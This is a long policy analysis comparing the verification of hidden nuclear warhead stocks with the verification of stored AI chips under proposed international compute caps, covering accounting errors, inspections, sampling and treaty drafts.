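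Chemical waste can provide another check. Plants extract plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel, and the isotopes in the highly radioactive waste left behind depend on how the reactor ran. *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste* (2024) is part of a recent effort to infer the reactor's history from that waste. It also cites a method for reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite, which the National Research Council had noted was lacking in 2005.

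Samples have exposed one incomplete declaration. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had extracted plutonium in a single campaign, but the agency's samples indicated three, according to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security*. The samples did not settle how much plutonium North Korea had extracted, which *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* still described as unresolved two decades later.

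Uranium production is harder to reconstruct. Fetter proposed measuring the isotopes in the waste from enrichment plants, but the United States alone stores about 500,000 tons of it in some 60,000 cylinders. In *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021), Connick, Hirst and colleagues object that the method needs all the waste, unmixed, and that an owner could defeat it by hiding some cylinders.

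They looked instead at PTFE, a plastic used for gaskets in enrichment plants. Uranium gas emits alpha particles, which break the plastic's long molecules. The shorter molecules crystallise more readily, so the plastic releases more heat as it solidifies after melting. In their tests, unexposed plastic released 18.9 joules per gram. They estimate that plastic exposed while a plant made enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon would release 27.3.

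Damage to a single gasket can't show whether a plant made weapon-grade uranium or about 280 times as much reactor fuel. A second gasket from another part of the plant could settle this. But the team irradiated its samples with an accelerator and based its estimates on modern centrifuge plants. Most existing weapon-grade uranium came from older plants that used a different process at higher pressure, and the team mentions those plants only as a possible extension.

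### The 2.8 tonnes in the American accounts

The United States has published unusually detailed plutonium accounts, which show how much error remains after decades of bookkeeping. *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the Energy Department's 1996 plutonium history, defines an inventory difference as the gap between the amount in the books and the amount that staff measure. For 1944 to 1994, the totals were:

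| | Tonnes of plutonium |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.4 |
| Removed (tests, waste, decay and transfers) | −9.2 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Expected stock | 102.3 |
| Actual stock | 99.5 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 |

At 4 kilograms per warhead, the figure used for the plutonium models earlier, this would be enough for:

2,800 kg / 4 kg = 700 warheads

The chapter attributes the difference to causes such as plutonium stuck inside equipment, poor measurements of waste, and recording errors, so plutonium for 700 warheads is not necessarily missing. About 68 per cent of the difference dates from before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate.

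Later work supports this explanation. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reduced the difference to 2.4 tonnes, enough for 600 warheads, after workers recovered plutonium while clearing out two old sites. Much of the rest seems to have been discarded as waste, in amounts that the old records understated.

The number still helps show what a foreign inspector could rule out. If the American government had secretly kept another 400 kilograms, enough for 100 warheads, the 1996 difference would have been 3.2 tonnes instead of 2.8, and the same causes could have explained it.

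### How much a cheat could hide in the error

A government can't safely hide an amount equal to the full margin of error, because it doesn't know whether the inspectors' estimate will be too high or too low. The National Research Council imagines a country with 100 tonnes of material, which inspectors can estimate to within 2 tonnes with 95 per cent confidence. The inspectors become suspicious if the country declares less than the bottom of their range.

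| Material hidden | Warheads at 4 kg each | Chance that the accounts raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 tonnes | 100 | 6% |
| 1 tonne | 250 | 16% |
| 2 tonnes | 500 | 50% |
| 3 tonnes | 750 | 84% |
| 4 tonnes | 1,000 | 98% |

The National Research Council calculated the risk for 0.4 tonnes, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions. A cautious cheat would therefore hide no more than about a fifth of the margin. The calculation assumes that the inspectors' estimate has no consistent bias, which is unlikely.

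The study estimated that accounting errors would be at least 2 per cent for plutonium and 4 per cent for highly enriched uranium. It concluded that Russia and the United States could each be confident of hiding enough material from the accountants to make several hundred weapons. Britain, France and China could hide enough for one or two dozen, and India, Israel and Pakistan enough for one or two at most.

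Russia has not published an inventory difference to compare with the American one. Diakov writes in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011) that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia declared how much it had made for weapons, so outsiders have to estimate each reactor's output from what they know of its design and history. *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management Use and Disposition* (NTI, 2024) gives a total of 128 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, plus or minus 8. In *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, Friess, Kütt and colleagues estimate that 88 tonnes, plus or minus 8, were in weapons or available for them at the start of 2024.

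Eight tonnes would be enough for 2,000 warheads, nearly three times the American figure. But the American figure is what the government could not explain with its own records, while the Russian one is the uncertainty of people who have never seen Russia's records. If Russia gave inspectors its records and they reduced the uncertainty to the National Research Council's 2 per cent, the margin on 128 tonnes would be about 2.6 tonnes. That is enough for 640 warheads, close to the American figure.

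The uncertainty about Russian uranium is larger. Friess and colleagues estimate that Russia has 672 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in weapons or available for them, plus or minus 120 tonnes. At 25 kilograms per weapon, 120 tonnes would be enough for 4,800 weapons.

Even a perfect estimate of the plutonium would not give the number of warheads. Russia's 88 tonnes is enough for 22,000 warheads at 4 kilograms each, about four times its estimated total arsenal. Inspectors would also need to know how much of the plutonium was in warheads and how much was in storage as metal or components.

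The amount of plutonium in each warhead matters too. The National Research Council gives the example of a country that declares 500 kilograms of plutonium, all of it in 100 weapons. If each weapon really contains 4 kilograms instead of 5, the country has enough left for 25 hidden ones. Governments keep these amounts secret, but inspectors could learn more as dismantling went on. If the country took apart 50 weapons of the same type and handed over 250 kilograms, its figure for the plutonium in the other 50 would be more credible.

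### Why hidden warheads matter more after deep cuts

If Russia hid 100 warheads today, they would be less than 2 per cent of its estimated 5,420. They would make little difference in a war, because the United States would still have thousands, many on submarines. Under a limit of 200 each, the same 100 would give Russia 300 warheads to the United States' 200, and if both countries had agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, they would give Russia a monopoly.

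The accounting error comes from decades of past production, so it would not shrink as arsenals did. Dismantling 4,000 warheads moves their plutonium to a different store but does not make a reactor log from 1955 more accurate. An error that governments can ignore when each has 5,000 warheads could therefore be larger than the whole permitted arsenal if the limit were 200.

Limiting launchers would only partly protect against hidden warheads. Fetter notes that a country might put reserve warheads on conventional aircraft and cruise missiles as well as existing nuclear ones. A few dozen hidden bombs would need far fewer aircraft than a large air force already has.

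A treaty that included China would face this problem even without deep cuts. Friess and colleagues estimate China's weapon plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, plus or minus 0.6 tonnes. An error of 0.6 tonnes would be enough plutonium for 150 warheads at 4 kilograms each, about a quarter of China's estimated arsenal.

### Someone who knows

The National Research Council considers a leak from an insider the surest way to find a hidden store. It gives the example of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's undeclared weapons work, and notes that even Iraq and North Korea had high-level defectors. Inspectors could ask for confidential interviews with people likely to know about a violation. A treaty could also require each country to pass a law obliging citizens to report violations and protecting those who do. A government could screen its staff but could never be sure that they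 would all stay loyal.

This works better against secret production than against a secret store. South Africa's weapons programme employed about 1,000 people over its life, while a warehouse needs only a few. A new reactor producing plutonium for about ten weapons a year would give off as much heat as a small city, which satellites could detect. A centrifuge plant of similar capacity would be harder to find, because it could fit in an ordinary industrial building and use about 300 kilowatts.

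American intelligence has a good record on the easier task of detecting nuclear weapons programmes. According to the National Research Council, it learned of every known foreign programme well before the country had a bomb. But it was often wrong about details, including how many weapons a country had built.

### Inspections on demand

A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it. A suspect-site inspection lets them visit a place that the owner has not declared and check for banned items. START I and several later treaties allowed some form of this. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which is not in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council would have to approve each inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

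A treaty between two countries would have no such committee to reject frivolous requests. Pomper and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on a list of sites open to challenge, or on features that would justify a challenge, such as typical bunkers, rail connections and special trucks. But many conventional ammunition depots have the same features, and Russia sometimes keeps nuclear warheads for hours or weeks at temporary sites that lack some of them. A cheating government could also learn from strict criteria what kind of building to avoid, while criteria loose enough to include any warehouse would expose military secrets across the country to a rival's inspectors.

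Pomper and colleagues would let the challenged side offer other evidence first, or allow access with sensitive equipment covered. The National Research Council was confident that the world would treat a refusal as an admission of guilt if the accuser had presented a serious case. That may be true of a warehouse that a defector has identified and satellites have photographed, but it is less convincing for a secret military site, as the refusals at Menzingen showed.

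### Sealing the history early

Governments could exchange sealed declarations now, including past production and the plutonium in each type of warhead, and open them only when their arsenals were much smaller. Declaring early would commit a government to its figures before it knew what evidence would appear later. If graphite samples or a defector contradicted those figures ten years later, the government could not quietly replace them. It would also have less reason to lie while no limit on its total stockpile was in force.

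A government could still leave 100 warheads out on the first day and seal a false history in which they never existed. Early sealing would make a large lie risky, because production evidence might expose it. But a lie about 100 warheads could fit within the 2 per cent error, and then probably only an insider or a lucky search would reveal it.

Much of the evidence also depends on cooperation, which has been shrinking. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an independent panel of experts, reports that in October 2025 Russia formally left an agreement with the United States on disposing of surplus weapon plutonium. At the start of 2025, a 1997 agreement still appeared to give the United States the right to monitor about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium, but the panel thinks it unlikely that American inspectors are visiting.

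## What AI chips in a warehouse reveal to an inspector

A secret warhead store and a store of AI chips can both look like any other warehouse. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Some are much faster than others, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion) calculations a second.

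*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Two of them cap computing speed, one at 10¹⁹ calculations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and the other at 10²⁰ (about 100,000 H100s). To enforce either cap, inspectors would have to find the chips, which is much easier while the chips are running.

### Heat, cooling and electricity

An H100 uses about 700 watts at full load. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 of them draw about 70 megawatts (MW), or about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment needed to carry it out of the building.

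Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, and describe how the cooling changes with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents running | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
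| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few small condensers beside a 12-metre container | Similar units are on 43% of American commercial buildings |

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 chips needs about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of large ones on such a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

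The 10 MW figure comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the figure rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but a more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to. The hit rate also does not measure false alarms, which would matter in a search of every commercial building in a large country.

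Electricity records offer a second check, if the utility shares them. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A government hiding a data centre could also generate the power on site, leaving no utility record.

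Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ones disguised as industrial buildings more likely than data centres on the seabed, partly because a large training cluster needs constant repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Even a well-hidden cluster would therefore need spare parts and technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

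If nobody hides a site, outsiders can also estimate how many chips it has. The research group Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then studies permits and company disclosures, as its *Methodology* explains. For one site in Nebraska, its *Google Omaha* estimates 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW for the computing equipment. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in 2028. That would be 4.5 times the computing power for 1.7 times the electricity, so an inspector who measured only the electricity, without knowing which chips were inside, could badly misjudge the computing power.

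Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes it as saying that some are too obscure to appear in news or databases, and that many sites under 100 MW could add up to significant computing power.

### When the chips are switched off

All of these methods detect a working data centre. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page from the satellite company SatVu, claims that thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres show when a data centre starts running and which of its buildings are drawing power. If so, the same images would show nothing unusual about a building full of switched-off chips.

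Stored chips draw no power, give off no heat and need no cooling plant, whether there are 10,000 or a million of them, so the 10 MW threshold does not apply to them. They also emit no distinctive radiation, so a hand-held detector that could pick up an unshielded plutonium warhead from across a room would not find a chip even if it were touching one.

Stored chips need less care than stored warheads. A dry, locked room is enough, with no earth-covered bunker and no visits to replace batteries or tritium. A stored chip therefore reveals even less from outside than a stored warhead does.

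Chips also take up surprisingly little space. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, is about 36 centimetres high, 48 wide and 90 deep. It weighs about 130 kilograms, as much as one of the model plutonium warheads described earlier. For 100,000 chips, an owner would need 12,500 of these servers:

12,500 × 0.36 m × 0.48 m × 0.90 m ≈ 1,900 cubic metres

If packing doubles the volume and the owner stacks the crates 4 metres high, they will cover a little under 1,000 square metres of floor. Allowing as much again for aisles gives about 2,000 square metres, the floor area Koopmanschap and Barten give for a site that runs 10,000 chips. The same building could therefore store ten times as many chips as it could run, and it would need no cooling towers. In a warehouse of 10,000 square metres, the crates and aisles would leave four fifths of the floor for other goods.

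The chips can also be stored outside servers. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a plug-in card, which is somewhat slower than the server version and measures about 27 by 11 by 4 centimetres. Without packaging, 100,000 of these cards would take up about 120 cubic metres, the volume of a small flat.

It takes far more chips than warheads to make a difference, though. Under a limit of 200 warheads, hiding 100 would be a serious violation. At 130 kilograms each, those 100 would weigh 13 tonnes. The 12,500 packed servers would weigh about 2,100 tonnes, or around a hundred truckloads. Someone might notice that many deliveries, or remember them later. But trucks come and go at a warehouse every day, and a satellite photograph of a truck would not show whether it was carrying servers or other goods.

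### Opening the crates

An inspector inside the warehouse has a much easier job than one inside a warhead bunker. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that governments could begin physical inspections immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They could do the same in a warehouse. For a more thorough check, they could pick servers at random, as they would pick warhead bunkers, and test them in four steps:

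1. The inspector opens the crate and compares the serial numbers on the server and its chips with the owner's declaration.
2. The inspector connects the server to a trusted power supply and computer, and removes every other connection.
3. The inspector's computer sends each chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.
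4. The server runs a long calculation to which the inspector already knows the answer, while the inspector times it and measures the power it draws.

The second step prevents the owner from passing the calculation to a real AI chip elsewhere. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the inspector would need a strong power supply and good ventilation, but not a laboratory.

The owner of stored AI chips has much less to fear from an inspection than the owner of stored warheads does. Anyone who buys an H100 can take it apart, so its design is not a state secret. Nvidia has trade secrets to protect, but inspectors can time a calculation without learning how the circuits work. A government that designed its own military chip might object even to the timing test, because the chip's speed could be secret.

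Running chips are more sensitive than stored ones because they hold AI models, data and code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for ways to check how a data centre uses its chips without exposing this information. Stored chips largely avoid the problem because their working memory is lost when the power goes off, and the owner can remove the disks before the inspector arrives. An inspector would not normally need an information barrier.

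The timed calculation also has an advantage over any warhead test. A fake warhead can give the right radiation readings, but the timed calculation directly measures how quickly the chips can calculate, which is what a compute cap limits. Suppose an owner copies the keys from 1,000 fast chips, moves those chips to a secret site and leaves 1,000 slow ones that answer with the copied keys. The slow chips will pass the key check but fail the timed one. Substitutes fast enough to pass both would be as useful as the chips they replaced, so the owner would gain nothing from the swap.

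### Dummy servers and false labels

An American criminal case suggests what can happen when inspectors do not switch on the equipment they inspect. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China in violation of export controls. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer between 2024 and 2025. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

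When the manufacturer's compliance team came to check on the servers in August 2025, the defendants allegedly showed it non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. The team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If each was supposed to hold eight chips, nearly 17,000 chips were missing. Prosecutors say the replicas were used again that December for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Security cameras allegedly recorded Ting-Wei Sun, one of the defendants, and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

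Most of this remains an allegation. Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

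If the account is accurate, the August audit failed for the same reason as the inspections in the 1967 warhead test that relied on outside appearance. A serial number on a sticker does not prove that the hardware under it is genuine. The replicas did not work, so the team could have exposed any one of them by plugging it in.

In a second case, real chips allegedly passed as something else. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, describes charges against a man whose workers, prosecutors say, removed Nvidia labels at American warehouses and replaced them with those of a fake company called SANDKYAN.

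Under a compute cap, false labels would probably tempt more owners than dummy chips would. An owner near the limit wants to appear to have fewer chips, and dummies only add to the count. Dummies would be useful to an owner who had declared a store of chips and then secretly moved some to a data centre, or who wanted credit for destroying chips while keeping the real ones, as with warhead hoaxes.

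To catch false labels, inspectors would have to open crates labeled as other goods. They could not do this freely in a warhead bunker, because an undeclared object might be a secret component. The owner of a commercial warehouse could still object on behalf of customers, but inspectors who found a rack of servers in a crate marked as furniture would recognize it.

### Chips that are harder to check

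The key check works only on chips that have a well-protected key. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. They think current chips probably need better protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues add that governments may not trust each other's suppliers and that owners may have to replace insecure chips. For an older chip with no key, inspectors would have to rely on the timed calculation and on tags and seals like those proposed for warheads.

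Some researchers propose using the key to track chips remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that accurate location reports from chips could help owners show that they have not diverted the chips. One way to locate a chip is to measure how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world, since a signal's travel time limits how far away the chip can be. A chip without power cannot respond. A missing response might mean that the chip is in storage, has broken down or is running at a secret site with its reporting disabled, so inspectors would still have to visit.

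Altered firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, is a more serious problem. An owner could use it to make a fast chip run slowly and identify itself as an older model that the cap does not cover. The timed calculation shows that a chip can run at least as fast as measured, but it cannot rule out a higher speed. Many chips have secure boot, which stops them from starting with software that the manufacturer has not signed. But a government that controlled the manufacturer could have the altered firmware signed too.

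Inspectors can take a few suspect chips at random, strip off the packaging and compare the circuits under a microscope with those of a known model. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so examining a few this way is affordable. Inspectors could not do the same to a warhead without exposing its design. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as an unsolved research problem. Inspectors would need a complete check of that kind to find a small hidden circuit among billions of transistors, but telling a large, fast chip from a small, slow one should be much easier.

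An owner could also store chips before they are finished. A die is the bare piece of silicon at the centre of a chip, and it cannot run the test because it has no power connections or memory that an inspector could use. About sixty dies the size of an H100's fit on a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, so 100,000 dies would need about 1,700 wafers. Packed in standard boxes of 25, the wafers would fit in one truck.

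Dies are less useful than finished chips because someone still has to package them with high-speed memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates advanced packaging and that only three companies make the memory. An owner with access to both could turn the dies into working chips later. Inspectors could identify dies under a microscope and count them, but the parties would first have to agree whether a die counts towards the cap, just as a warhead declaration has to specify whether a half-assembled weapon counts.

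## Whether a compute cap could leave stored chips uncounted

A compute cap has to specify which chips count towards it. It could count only chips installed in data centres with power and cooling, much as the strategic arms treaties counted launchers and the warheads on them. An owner could then store any number of chips without using any of its allowance. Alternatively, the cap could count every manufactured chip, wherever it is, until it is destroyed.

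Stores of unused chips already exist, though not to evade a treaty. In a podcast interview in late 2025, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings. He did not say how many.

The case for ignoring stored chips is that they compute nothing. A chip needs power, and a large training run also needs cooling and a fast network between the chips. An H100 stored for a year loses a year of computing that it cannot make up later. A company would also rarely store chips by choice, because 100,000 idle H100s at $30,000 each would tie up $3 billion. If the cap limits the computing a party does, stored chips do not matter as long as they stay in storage.

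Stored chips matter if the cap is meant to limit what a party could do at short notice. How much they matter depends on how quickly the owner could bring them into use and whether anyone would notice.

### From the warehouse to a working data centre

The best-known example of fast construction is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in a disused factory in Memphis in 2024. According to Nvidia, xAI built the facility and its cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days, and began training 19 days after the first rack arrived. Nvidia said systems of this size usually take many months or years.

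The 19 days may be the better guide for stored chips, because an owner could prepare the building, power supply and cooling first and bring in the chips last. Satellites could see a new site with enough cooling for 100,000 chips while it stood empty, so a careful cheat would use existing data centres.

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity, and a 2024 figure that over 80 per cent of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. A government could switch off ordinary servers at 20 sites and put 5,000 stored chips in each, giving it 100,000 working chips for about 120 MW. From above, each building would look the same and give off much the same heat. AI servers use more power per rack, so some sites would need new wiring or cooling first, but H100s can run with air cooling.

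The 20 sites would then have to work together. Google has already trained a Gemini model across several data centres, using its own very fast links. Scher and Thiergart expect training over many sites to become practical for governments, and suggest that even a 30 per cent higher cost would not deter a government determined to cheat. The 30 per cent figure is only illustrative, and much of the research they rely on used small models.

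The spare power in these data centres is equivalent to the empty places on American and Russian missiles. The table compares how long each would take to fill. The warhead times are the estimates given earlier, and the first chip time is inferred from Colossus.

| What comes out of storage | Where it goes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs and cruise missiles | Bombers | Hours or days |
| Warheads | Submarine missiles | Months |
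| Warheads | All land-based missiles | Several years |
| 100,000 AI chips | Data centres with power and cooling ready | Perhaps a few weeks |
| 100,000 AI chips | An existing building without them | About four months at the fastest |
| 100,000 AI chips | A new site with a new power supply | Many months to years |

A warhead is ready for use once it is on the missile, but chips then have to run for some time. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. For 100,000 H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, such a run would take:

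10²⁷ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

With the power ready, the owner would need about four and a half months to take the chips out of storage and finish training a model. With a build as fast as Colossus's, it would need about eight. That would give other governments some time to notice and object. The strictest proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴ calculations, which the same chips would reach in less than three hours, so almost all the warning time would come from installing them.

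A compute cap could account for spare room in data centres with a counting rule like START I's, attributing chips to every data centre according to its power supply, at one H100-equivalent per kilowatt. A 100 MW site would count as 100,000 H100-equivalents even if half its racks were empty, so an owner would gain nothing by leaving room for stored chips.

This would work less well than it did for silos. Ordinary data centres would have to count too, or owners could put uncounted chips in them. The number per kilowatt would also go out of date, because the computing power that chips deliver per watt has been multiplying by about 1.6 each year, according to figures cited by Scher and Thiergart. At that rate, after three years an owner could replace old chips with new ones from storage and get about four times as much computing power from the same electricity, without changing its count.

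### Counting from the factory

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips used for AI, so inspectors could record each chip as it was made and follow it from there. Inspectors searching for data centres would still be looking for AI chips, and they would enter many buildings that have nothing to do with AI, including some that run classified government networks.

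Under this rule, chips in a warehouse count the same as chips in use. The number that should exist is the number made minus the number destroyed, and the owners have to show where they all are. Stored warheads never had a starting figure of this kind that the other side could check.

A factory could still report fewer chips than it made. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, checking purchases of materials and monitoring everything that leaves the factory, as inspectors did at the missile plant in Votkinsk. An owner could also pretend to destroy chips and keep them. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the agreement could require owners to store unwanted chips under supervision until they were obsolete.

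A secret factory is a smaller worry for now. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, and that governments could halt production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

The harder problem is the chips that factories have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to tally the world's leading AI chips.

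| | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China | 1.1 |
| Held by smaller companies or unknown owners elsewhere | 3.4 |

They think further work, which nobody has yet done, could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be about 5 per cent of the total. If they were all as fast as an H100, their combined speed would be ten times the higher of the two caps on computing speed described earlier, and a hundred times the lower one. The chips are unlikely to be in one place or under one owner, so a million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden stock.

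Tracing a chip to its owner also does not show whether it is in use. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. Some of the other 12.7 million with known owners could be in storerooms like Microsoft's without changing the tally.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Adding these chips to the untraced ones would be wrong, because the tally may already include them, either under China or under a company elsewhere that bought them and passed them on.

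A count of finished chips would miss unpackaged dies. The Chinese company Huawei obtained a large stock of dies from TSMC through an intermediary, with published estimates ranging from about 2 million to nearly 3 million. Its leading chip at the time used two dies, so the stock was enough for 1 million to 1.5 million chips if Huawei could get the memory for them. Huawei has since turned many of the dies into chips, and outsiders do not know how many are left. To include such a stock, a production count has to start when the factory makes the dies, before packaging.

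### Checking 20 million items

There are about 2,000 times as many leading AI chips as there are American and Russian warheads. That sounds unmanageable, but inspectors can check a sample, and the formula for finding false warhead records works for chips as well. Suppose owners have declared all 20.2 million chips and secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. For a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip, inspectors would have to ask for:

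ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 10,000 / 20,200,000) ≈ 4,650 chips

Inspectors would need 114 checks to find one of 100 false entries in a list of 5,000 warheads. Chips require about 40 times as many checks, but each is far easier to arrange than a visit to a warhead bunker.

Baker did a similar calculation in 2023 for a much larger world stock of 2.5 billion chips. If a serious violation required between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 a year. He estimated that the International Atomic Energy Agency already examined about 140,000 items a year in its inventories of nuclear material, and it also checked 25,000 seals. The chip workload would be within ten times that of an inspectorate governments already fund.

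An owner could always claim that the chip an inspector asked to see had left the warehouse that morning. Baker suggests requiring every site to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them, so that inspectors have time to find them.

As with warheads, sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list.

### A draft agreement that counts stored chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. In their November 2025 draft, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The main limits would apply to training runs, but to enforce them the coalition would place nearly all AI chips under inspection, including chips in storage.

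The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, and chips can form a cluster simply by being in the same place. One of its examples is three eight-chip servers in the same building. Three such servers stored in crates in a warehouse would therefore be covered, even if nobody had connected them.

The coalition's members would have to do the following:

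- gather every covered cluster into declared sites within 120 days
- submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before moving any of these chips, and wait for approval
- count broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction

Companies could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Monitoring of new chips would run from the factory until someone installed them at a declared site. The coalition could also limit yearly production, so that no country built up a stock it could use after leaving the agreement.

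If inspectors could not tell whether a site was carrying out a banned training run, the owner would have to turn off its chips, and inspectors or approved equipment would continuously confirm that they stayed off. Confirming that chips are off is much simpler than checking what running chips are doing. Inspectors can easily understand a cut power cable and a sealed door, but they need a good deal of access and technology to tell the training of a new model from the use of an old one. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the fallback if every other check fails.

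Declared chips in storage would be the easiest chips to monitor under this draft, whereas the nuclear treaties did not give inspectors access to stored warheads.

The draft's exemption for small stocks is a weakness. It covers sets of up to 16 H100s, so that inspectors can leave hobbyists alone. An owner could in principle spread 100,000 chips over 6,250 places and keep each set within the exemption. The draft forbids splitting up chips for this purpose, but inspectors would still have to detect the split. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so one such set poses little threat until the owner combines it with others.

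Finding the smaller clusters would also be slow. The expected timeline in an appendix to the draft has governments finding clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 within 10 days and more than 100 within 100 days. It allows up to two years for the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in the main text. An owner who wanted to hide a stock would have most of that time to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that showing that no country was running a secret project with undeclared chips would be a significant challenge. For that they rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections of suspect sites. They also accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

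### Owners and their records

A government that hides a warhead controls the plant that made it, the bunker that stores it and the records of both. Private companies own most AI chips, and a sale leaves records with the manufacturer, the server maker, the distributor and the buyer. Customs offices, banks and auditors may have others. Someone hiding 10,000 chips would have to make all these records agree, or buy the chips through people willing to lie. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government projects have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

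This advantage is weaker where one government controls the whole supply chain. If Chinese factories made chips for the Chinese state, the maker's and buyer's records would not be independent, and American inspectors would have to rely on China's word nearly as much as they rely on Russia's about its warheads. They could still monitor the factories.

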